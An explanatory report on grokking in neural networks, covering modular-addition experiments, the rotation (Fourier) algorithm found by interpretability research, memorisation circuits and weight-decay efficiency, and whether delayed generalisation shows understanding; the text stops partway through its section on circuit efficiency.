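# Does grokking show that neural networks learn a different algorithm late in training, and is that understanding?

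## What grokking is and the argument built on it

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every example in its training data correctly while still failing on examples outside that data. Training continues for a long time with no apparent improvement, and then the network begins to answer the outside examples correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022, in small networks that did arithmetic on a limited set of numbers. Such runs would ordinarily have been stopped long before the improvement came. One interpretation is that the network first memorised the answers and then switched to a method that works them out. Some writers go further and say that the network came to understand its task.

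### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It usually repeats this over several layers. In the arithmetic tasks used in most grokking research, the network outputs a score for every possible answer, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer.

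Training sets the weights. In one training step, a program runs the network on some examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This error is called the loss, and it falls as the network's confidence in the right answer rises. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples for which the network ranks the right answer first. The loss can therefore keep changing for thousands of steps while accuracy stays the same.

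Researchers split the available examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, which they use only to measure whether the network can do more than repeat its training answers. (Many papers on grokking call the test set a validation set.) A network that scores well on the training set and badly on the test set has overfitted. One common remedy is weight decay, a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero during training, so a large weight persists only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the pull.

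The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock, on which five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers often divide by 97, so 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn any order among the symbols from the examples.

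### The discovery

OpenAI researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorised the examples but failed on new ones until the pair left some runs going for days instead of hours. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?*, the team's leader, Alethea Power, gives a slightly different account, in which a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training.

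In *Grokking*, the paper that followed, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on about a dozen operations. Most were arithmetic modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials. The others combined permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. Each operation gives a finite table with one correct entry per cell, and the network had to fill in the blanks from a random selection of cells, much as in a Sudoku.

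Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level and barely changed before step 100,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

The size of that delay owes something to showmanship. Power and colleagues ran the experiment without weight decay in order to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, and most of their other runs used weight decay. A more ordinary case comes from Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, who trained a small network on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. They define the delay as

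ΔT = T_grok − T_train,

where T_train is the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99 per cent and T_grok the first step at which test accuracy does. In their baseline run the network fitted the training set by step 1,000 and generalised at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. They describe test accuracy during the wait as near chance, but give it as about 20 per cent, and blind guessing among 97 answers would score about 1 per cent. Repeating the run from other random starting weights gave delays between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and one run never generalised within the 400,000 steps allowed.

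The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, Power and colleagues found that 1 per cent less data added 40 to 50 per cent to the median time before generalisation. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, with little delay. In *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) saw the same pattern in a small replication with addition modulo 97. At 15 per cent of the table, their transformer never generalised. At 30 per cent, it fitted the training set by about step 200 and answered everything correctly by step 9,100. At 45 per cent, the delay was shorter.

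Weight decay matters about as much. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most of the other training variants they tried. Increasing it helps only up to a point. In one type of network, Manir and Rupa got no generalisation in 400,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.00001, an average delay of 220,000 steps at 0.0001, and one of about 25,000 at 0.001. At 0.002 the network could no longer fit even its training set. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, reports the same pattern in a language model with fewer than 12,000 weights. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20 per cent to 90 per cent and then fell to zero. Ootani also tried changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which a computer adds up rounded numbers. This flipped the outcome in 49 of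 300 paired runs without shifting the overall rate, so a single training curve is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Ootani counts any run that reaches 70 per cent test accuracy as grokking, but in the runs he plots, test accuracy followed training accuracy quite closely. This report follows a chapter of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which warns against applying the word to every late improvement and reserves it for a large gap between fitting the data and generalising.

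In the original experiments, the networks never generalised on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed on unseen equations even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Power and colleagues also deliberately put wrong answers into the training set. The networks fitted these too, and up to 1,000 of them did little harm to accuracy on unseen equations. The networks had ample room to memorise everything, so lack of space cannot have forced them to find a rule.

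Power and colleagues use the word "grokking" without explaining it. "Grok" is a Martian word in Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It literally means "to drink", and figuratively, in the definition Quanta Magazine quotes, to understand something "so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the process being observed". Programmers had borrowed it decades earlier for knowing a system inside out. In machine learning it is officially the name of a pattern in a graph, where one curve rises long after another. But because the word means understanding, it has surely encouraged people to read the graph as showing that the network has come to understand.

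### The argument in six premises

Much of the writing on grokking moves quickly from the graph to claims about what the network has learned. Ootani introduces grokking as a way to study when a network "converts memorization into an algorithm", and *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts fitting the training set with "discovering a generalizing internal rule". The software engineer Sean Goedecke goes further in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, saying that training a model for long enough can pressure it into "actually understanding" its data. He is explaining *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that proposes training enormous networks on small datasets in the hope that they will generalise as people do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", but it shows how ambitious the proposals based on a result about remainders can be.

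Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. After it generalises, the network runs an algorithm that computes the rule.
2. Before that, it relied on a memorising mechanism.
3. The memorising mechanism and the algorithm differ in kind.
4. The network acquired the algorithm late in training.
5. In general, a long delay is a sign of such a change.
6. A network that runs the algorithm thereby understands the task.

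An algorithm here means a procedure, described by the intermediate quantities it computes and the steps that connect them. A memorising mechanism is a part of the network that gives right answers on training examples without computing the rule behind them; a generalising mechanism also gives right answers on unseen examples. Most of the dispute over the third premise depends on the difference between a refinement and a change of algorithm. A refinement keeps the intermediate quantities and steps of a computation and makes them more accurate or efficient. A change of algorithm alters which intermediate quantities the network computes, or how it combines them.

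A toy example from Pearce and colleagues illustrates the distinction and shows why it is hard to draw. They trained a small network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are noise. The network first fitted the training strings by using large weights on all thirty positions, a solution that worked only for those strings. Much later, the weights on the 27 irrelevant positions shrank almost to nothing and test accuracy became perfect. The early and late networks can naturally be described as using two different procedures, one that exploits chance patterns in the training strings and one that checks three digits. The change can also be described as one computation gradually losing its errors, since most of the weights moved smoothly from their early values to their late ones, and the sharp improvement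 came when weight decay removed the last few connections to the noise. Choosing between these descriptions requires a criterion for when two algorithms are the same, which a training curve does not provide.

The first four premises concern one network at a time, and researchers can check them by examining its internal workings. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a network that had grokked modular addition and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Quanta Magazine reports Nanda's view that memorising and generalising are two different algorithms that compete inside the network until the memorising one loses. The fourth premise is less secure than it looks, because accuracy can jump late even if the network started learning the algorithm early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, points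 out that the generalising part can grow throughout the wait while memorisation still produces the answers.

Even if all four are true of Nanda's network, that does not show that a long delay indicates a change of algorithm elsewhere. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The model computes a weighted sum throughout training and only the coefficients change, so by the definitions above this is refinement. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes how this can happen. A model may already have nearly the right coefficient on the feature that matters, while leftover contributions from irrelevant features keep its test accuracy below the threshold. Fitting the data, learning the useful feature and scoring well on the test are separate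 events, and the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

The delay also depends on settings that have no obvious connection with which algorithm the network ends up using. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, where it does. Pearce and colleagues found that with somewhat stronger weight decay, their network learned the general solution without the delay. So a network can learn a rule without grokking, and it can also grok without changing its procedure.

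The premise about delays in general matters most to those who want to apply the argument to large language models. With modular addition, researchers can read the algorithm off the weights, so they don't need to infer it from the curve. Nobody can yet do this for most tasks in a large model, so the curve may be the only evidence. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have found grokking in the strict sense almost only in small, fully specified tasks, although general-purpose language models have shown similar behaviour.

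The sixth premise can fail for a different reason. It infers understanding from a fact about computation, and no measurement of the network justifies that inference. Power and colleagues observed that multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) has the same table as addition modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. This is because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers of 5 means adding their exponents, which wrap around at 96. If a network receives only arbitrary symbols, nothing in its input distinguishes the two operations. Even if its algorithm is flawless, nothing inside the network makes it an adder rather than a multiplier, so it is hard to say that it understands addition. A defender of the premise can answer that the network understands the structure the two operations share, and that this structure is the real content of the task. That may be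 right, but the answer relies on a theory of what understanding is, and that theory would need its own defence even if we knew every detail of the network's algorithm.

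## The algorithm found inside a network that learned modular addition

The best evidence for the first premise, that a network runs an algorithm after it generalises, comes from one small transformer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it computes its answers. Much of the later work on modular addition extends or corrects their analysis.

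There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, a and b, to add modulo 113. The training set held a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and the researchers tested the network on the rest. The network reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Its single layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the two numbers. In the second part, each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of that information and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A final set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into scores.

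Nanda and colleagues trained the network with strong weight decay. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### Addition by rotation

The network adds by angles, placing the numbers around several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle w_k n, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding 1 to n therefore moves it 1/113 of a full turn at frequency 1, and 14/113 at frequency 14. At every frequency, 113 steps make a whole number of turns, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by 113 sit at the same angle.

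A point on a circle has a horizontal coordinate, the cosine of its angle, and a vertical coordinate, the sine. The network works with these coordinates, in four steps:

1. On each circle in use, a sits at the angle α = w_k a and b at the angle β = w_k b. The network looks up cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β in its embedding, the table of learned values that represents each input symbol.
2. It combines them into the coordinates of the summed angle:
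 cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
 sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. It compares the result with the angle γ = w_k c of every candidate answer c:
 cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ
 This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. It adds up these values over all the frequencies in use. The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

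Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of splitting patterns into waves; "rotation algorithm" is a plainer name for it.

Take 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. Their network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 55 sits at 92/113 of a turn and 71 at 90/113. Together they make 182/113, which is 69/113 after dropping the full turn, and 13 sits at exactly that point. With equal weight on all five frequencies, four of the candidate answers score as follows (the totals use unrounded values):

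| Frequency | 13 (correct) | 14 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The number 14, next to 13, scores very badly because consecutive numbers sit almost opposite each other at frequency 52. The number 21 scores much better at frequency 14. It is eight places from 13, and eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn, so it scores 0.998 there. But at frequency 35 it falls on the far side of the circle from 13. The highest-scoring wrong answers overall are 29 and 110, sixteen places either side of 13, and they reach only 2.59. The actual network multiplies such totals by large weights, so a lead of 2.41 is enough to make it nearly certain of 13.

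One frequency would be enough in principle, since only the right answer scores exactly 1, but the lead over the runner-up would be minute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, worked out how many are needed for a comfortable lead. Suppose a network uses m frequencies picked at random for a modulus n. If

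m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm. For n = 113, this means that four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the frequencies that McCracken and colleagues counted in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve too. They interpret each frequency as picking out a family of answers that lie close together on its circle, such as 110, 5, 13, 21 and 29 at frequency 14. The right answer is the one that all the families share. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result that recovers a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors.

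### Evidence from the weights

A person could write down this algorithm without looking at a network, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that their network uses it. They began with the embedding. Any list of 113 values is a mixture of waves at 56 possible frequencies (plus a constant), and a list with no pattern contains all of them. In the trained embedding, only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Since the input symbols are arbitrary, these waves are very unlikely to be an accident, but their presence alone doesn't show that the network uses them.

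The weights that convert neuron outputs into scores are more informative. Ten directions capture almost all of what these weights do, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. The researchers then measured what the neurons deliver along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14 they found approximately

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b),

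which is very nearly 44 times the formula for cos(w₁₄(a + b)), minus sign included. Across the ten directions, the corresponding formula reproduced between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance (the variation from one pair of numbers to another). A weighted sum of just five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c.

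Individual neurons also fit the pattern. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves and products of waves at a single frequency explain more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's output, so the neurons can be grouped by frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

The most direct test is ablation, removing part of a network's computation to see what depended on it. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. When they blocked the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would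 get by giving every answer the same probability.

The harmful ablations are stronger evidence than the helpful ones. The 70 per cent improvement makes little practical difference, because both losses are so close to zero that the network is practically certain either way. But the helpful ablations are evidence against a second method in the 5 per cent of the variance that the five-cosine formula leaves unexplained. If the network needed that remainder, deleting it should have done some damage.

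Four more runs from other random starting weights used the same algorithm with different frequencies, three or four in each. Two-layer transformers and networks trained on the moduli 53 and 109 also used it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that all the networks they trained with weight decay that generalised use some version of it. The cosine formula fits some networks less closely. It explained just 63.9 per cent of the variance in the scores of one network, which was trained on 80 per cent of the table and used only two frequencies. It explained between 71 and 74 per cent for networks trained with light dropout (a method that switches off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay. The algorithm does not depend on delayed generalisation, since networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the table generalised immediately and learned the same algorithm.

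Later studies have found evidence of the same waves with other methods and in other kinds of model. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used a matrix that records how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. The main patterns in this matrix matched the Fourier frequencies in a network trained on modular addition, although the method isn't designed to find waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the angle-addition formulas in an image-generating model that had grokked addition with pictures of numbers. Its analysis covers the case where each number always has the same picture, so the pictures are not very different from symbols. Most surprisingly, *Emergence in non-neural models* reports both grokking and features that carry out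 Fourier multiplication in recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks and do not learn by gradient descent (the small downhill steps that train a network). The rotation algorithm therefore seems to come more from the structure of modular addition than from anything peculiar to transformers.

### How the mechanism grows

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism's growth during training even while test accuracy stays flat. Both start by splitting the network's scores into waves.

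To calculate restricted loss, the researchers filter out everything in the scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If restricted loss is low, the rotation mechanism can solve the task on its own. To calculate excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training examples. A memorising mechanism should be spread over all the frequencies, so losing five of them would hardly affect it. If excluded loss is high, the network depends on rotation even for examples it has already seen.

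These measures divide the run into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, because the network is fitting its training examples without the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test losses are flat, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall, and the sum of the squared weights falls. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carry out an algorithm. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of the squared weights and the test loss drop sharply, and the embedding becomes more concentrated on a few frequencies. In the four other runs, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases varied in length.

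So the jump in test accuracy comes after most of the mechanism is in place. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the rotation mechanism multiplies the totals in the table above by some strength g, so that 13 leads the next-highest answers by 2.41g. If 55 + 71 is not in the training set, the memorising mechanism adds scores unrelated to the sum, which may favour some wrong answer by an amount h. The network gets the sum right roughly when 2.41g exceeds h. Over thousands of epochs, g may grow and h may shrink, but accuracy on this sum changes only once. If most unseen sums reach that point at about the same time, test accuracy jumps even though the network is changing gradually. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the change either, because one mechanism or the other produces the right answers on the training examples throughout.

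Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with the filter applied, and the filtered network generalised before the unfiltered one did. That comparison slightly overstates the algorithm's progress, because the filter would raise the accuracy even of a pure look-up table. Such a table gives the right answer a score of L for each training pair and gives everything else zero. About 34 of the 113 pairs with any given sum are in the training set, so the right answer's average score over those 113 pairs is 0.3L. The filter keeps only patterns that depend on a + b, which amounts to averaging over pairs with the same sum, so the filtered table would slightly favour the right answer even on pairs it does not contain. The preference is around half a per cent of L for each frequency, which is enough to raise accuracy but too little to bring the loss anywhere near zero. Together, the fall in restricted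 loss and the rise in excluded loss are therefore better evidence of a growing algorithm than filtered accuracy is.

Both measures also rely partly on hindsight, since the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the measures to predict when the jump will happen.

Weight decay seems to drive the process in these transformers. Without it, or some other restraint on the network, they never generalised, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorisation needs more weight with every added example, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the algorithm can reach a given training loss with less weight, so weight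 decay favours it. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in training can have a similar effect.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, offer a theory of why such measures track grokking at all. They argue that once a network has fitted its training set, weight decay pushes its embeddings towards an even arrangement, in which the step from each number to the next is small and regular. Strong peaks at a few frequencies would then be an indirect sign of this evenness. They propose measuring it directly, by the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

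MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

where p is the modulus and φ(i) is the embedding of the number i. In their experiments with four moduli between 47 and 379, this quantity changed in step with test loss. It is much easier to compute than restricted loss and requires no knowledge of the final frequencies. But the formula does not correct for the overall size of the embeddings, so it also falls when weight decay simply shrinks them. Evenness cannot be the full explanation in any case, and Gu and colleagues themselves say that it is not sufficient for grokking.

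The boundary between circuit formation and cleanup may also be specific to Nanda's set-up. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler two-layer network, without attention, on three quarters of the table for addition modulo 23. They too found memorisation followed by two further stages, but circuit formation and cleanup overlapped. When test loss fell sharply, the weights were still growing while weight decay removed unwanted frequencies. The total of squared weights falls during circuit formation in Nanda's run, but such a fall is evidently not a reliable sign of circuit formation in other networks.

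### What the neurons do

The second step of the algorithm needs products, such as cos(w_k a) times cos(w_k b), but a neuron that adds up its inputs and cuts off negative values has no obvious way to multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed that attention helps compute these products and that the neurons output the right ones, but not how the neurons produce them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that this left the neuron layer as a black box, and that checking its output on every possible input does not explain how it works.

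Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a related transformer with fixed attention, which simply averages the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method, a rival to adding the angles). Each neuron there responds to a wave with its own starting point, or phase, φ, and its effect on the scores is a wave with phase 2φ. Adding up the neurons in one frequency group then approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

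where φ runs once around the circle, k stands for the frequency already converted into an angle, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the schoolbook method of estimating an area. Yip and colleagues used this account to derive limits on the layer's error without running the network on every pair, and they confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

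He and colleagues give a simpler version of the same idea. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². If a neuron adds a wave for a to a wave for b and squares the result, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ, and they cancel if the phases in a group are evenly spread around the circle. He and colleagues call this majority voting, because each neuron gives a distorted signal but the distortions cancel when the signals are added. Real neurons apply a cut-off instead of squaring, but the algorithm does not require exact squaring. When He and colleagues replaced the cut-off in a trained network with squaring, or with taking the absolute value, the network still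 answered every sum correctly. When they replaced it with cubing, or with no operation at all, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the same as guessing modulo 23.

This analysis also corrects the simplified account of the third step. The factor in front of the brackets depends on a − b and does not cancel. In He's idealised network, which uses every frequency equally, this factor produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5, the highest peak is at 8, with false peaks at 6 and 10. The network still gets the right answer, but by a slightly different method from the one in the formulas.

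The waves themselves are not always cosines. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97 and found that the input weights of most neurons switch between a high and a low value with almost nothing in between. They are square waves. The phases still add almost perfectly: a neuron's output phase is the sum of its phases for a and b. Swaroop also built networks by hand from ideal waves, and at 256 neurons the version with square input waves answered 98.5 per cent of sums correctly, against 97.9 per cent for cosines. With neurons of the older "tanh" type, which squash their input smoothly instead of cutting it off, the phases add up only to within half a turn, and the algorithm appears to be somewhat different. What survives in most of these networks is the addition of phases on several circles. The exact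 cosines and sines in Nanda's description belong to his type of network. (Swaroop found much of the phase pattern in networks that had only just memorised their examples, which bears on when the algorithm is learned.)

### Why training finds rotations

These findings describe the finished mechanism and how it grows, but they don't explain why training produces waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that Fourier analysis proves that an efficient solution exists, but not that gradient descent must find it quickly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that earlier theoretical work often begins by writing the weights as a sum of waves, which assumes the connection that needs explaining. It instead starts from the training examples, derives the largest terms in the weight adjustments they cause, and tries to show that those terms select particular frequencies.

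He and colleagues partly explain how each neuron settles on one frequency in two-layer networks with squaring neurons and small random starting weights. At the start, each neuron's weights contain a little of every frequency. All of them grow, each at a rate that depends on its current size and on how well its input and output phases match. The frequency that starts out largest and best matched outgrows the others and eventually dominates the neuron. They prove this, and it would explain why Nanda's five runs settled on different sets of frequencies. The task makes the network use circles, but which circles it uses depends on the random starting weights. The proof covers only early training in a simplified network, so it does not show that the same happens in transformers.

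It is also unclear how far the learned rule extends. Nanda's training pairs were a random sample from the whole table, so every unseen sum had training examples nearby. Gu and colleagues removed a square block from the table for addition modulo 97 and trained on 30 per cent of what was left. With a block of 31 by 31 sums missing, test accuracy peaked at 99 per cent. Even if every error fell inside the block, the network must have answered more than nine tenths of it correctly, as expected if it computes the rule. With a block of 61 by 61 missing, accuracy peaked at 57 per cent. If the network got everything outside the block right, it answered only about an eighth of the block correctly. A complete rotation algorithm should work equally well there, since it treats all parts of the table alike. But removing the larger block also reduced the training set to 18 per cent of the full table, and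 in Nanda's experiments networks trained on 20 per cent or less did not grok within 40,000 epochs. The network may have failed because the block was missing, or because it had too few examples to form the algorithm.

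## What the network does while it only memorises

The second premise is that the network relied on a memorising mechanism before it generalised. At that stage it answered every training sum correctly and failed on most others, so it must have been getting its right answers in some way that didn't work elsewhere. This describes the network's behaviour, but not the mechanism behind it. Researchers know far less about what produces those early answers than about the rotation algorithm, and some of what they have found doesn't look much like memorising.

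### Memorising without a table

A conventional program could memorise sums in a table with one row for each. A network has only weights, but it can imitate a table. For example, a neuron could add 1 if the first number is 55 and 1 if the second is 71, subtract 1 from the total, and replace a negative result with zero. It would then output 1 for 55 + 71 and 0 for every other sum. A large weight from this neuron to the answer 13 would store one row. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 neurons and was trained on about 3,830 sums, so many sums must have shared neurons.

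In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry treat memorising as many tiny circuits, one for each training example. Each circuit is about as hard to learn as a single weight. The circuits barely interfere with one another because, in a network with many more weights than examples, the adjustments that suit different examples point in almost unrelated directions. One training step can therefore make progress on all of them. The rotation circuit is harder to start because waves in the embedding are of little use until the neurons combine them and the output weights use the result. At first, each part reduces the loss only slightly. This would explain why the network memorises first.

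The table with one neuron per sum is an algorithm if an algorithm is a procedure with definite intermediate quantities and steps. It checks the input against each stored sum and outputs the answer attached to the match. A trained network may not memorise in such an orderly way. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) admit that they "do not understand the algorithm underlying memorisation". They take out the part of the scores that fits the rotation algorithm and count everything left over as memorising, but that remainder could contain almost anything. This is compatible with the second premise, which only requires a memorising mechanism to give right answers on training examples without computing the rule. The third premise is harder to defend, because it compares two algorithms and researchers have described only one of them.

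### Two sets of neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that different neurons produce a network's answers before and after it generalises. Their task resembles the one that Pearce and colleagues used. Each example is a string of 40 digits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the digits in three fixed positions, which the input doesn't mark. The training set held 1,000 of the about a trillion possible strings. The network had one layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained with some weight decay. It grokked, with test accuracy jumping from chance to 100 per cent.

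To find out which neurons mattered at each stage, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights, then deleted them from the smallest upwards for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The group that remained was large before the jump, which is why they call it dense. When test loss fell, the group shrank by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended up with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

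They also traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons had weights of about the same average size as the rest, and then their weights grew rapidly. The weights of the neurons most active during memorisation grew slightly and then shrank to almost nothing. After the jump, the surviving neurons alone reproduced all the network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons reproduced them less well than before. So in this network, one group of neurons largely replaced another.

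The method identifies neurons but does not show what they compute. Merrill and colleagues suggest an answer based on the size of the final group. Three digits can form eight patterns, so eight neurons can recognise one pattern each and pass on the matching answer. They also designed a version with six neurons. If the trained networks work like this, their late mechanism is a look-up table with eight rows. Unlike a table of memorised examples, it generalises, because its rows cover every pattern of the three digits that matter and ignore the other 37. The only evidence for this design is the number of neurons, though, and Merrill and colleagues describe another network that solves the task with four.

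The early mechanism is also less simple than its name suggests. Merrill and colleagues write that it is "not exactly memorizing". They base this on a transformer trained on modular addition, which got some unseen sums right before it generalised. The proportion matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with their numbers swapped, as if a network that had seen 55 + 71 could also answer 71 + 55. With division, where the order of the numbers matters, test accuracy stayed near zero at this stage.

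In Manir and Rupa's baseline run, test accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent before grokking, far above chance, probably because the network had learned that order doesn't matter in addition. They trained it on 20 per cent of the table. For a randomly chosen training set, the mirror image of an unseen sum (b + a for a + b) is in the training set about 20 per cent of the time. A network that had memorised its examples and learned only that order doesn't matter would therefore score about 20 per cent. Varma and colleagues mention memorising with and without this shortcut, and treat the two as one for their purposes. But a network that uses the shortcut has already learned part of the rule before grokking, because the shortcut is a property of addition and works on sums the network has never seen.

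### Why memorising becomes expensive

The parity experiment leaves a puzzle. If the memorising mechanism already answers every training example correctly, why does further training replace it? Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, answer in terms of efficiency, meaning how large a circuit's scores are for a given weight norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In their set-up, training minimises

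L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit is the error on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the norm and α is the strength of weight decay. Once the network ranks every right answer first, multiplying all its scores by the same factor above 1 makes it more confident and lowers L_fit further. But larger scores need larger weights, which increase the other term. If two circuits give the same answers on the training set, the network can reduce the total by relying more on the one that needs less norm. Test accuracy rises as a by-product.

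The exact definition takes some care. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by 2^κ, so the ratio of score to norm depends on how strongly a circuit is already active. Varma and colleagues therefore compare circuits at the same score size. If P is the norm a circuit needs to produce scores of that size, a smaller P means a more efficient circuit. They then prove, for a simplified model with κ below 2, that the loss is lowest when each circuit's strength w satisfies

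w ∝ P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

For κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3, so a circuit that needs half the norm ends up eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains.

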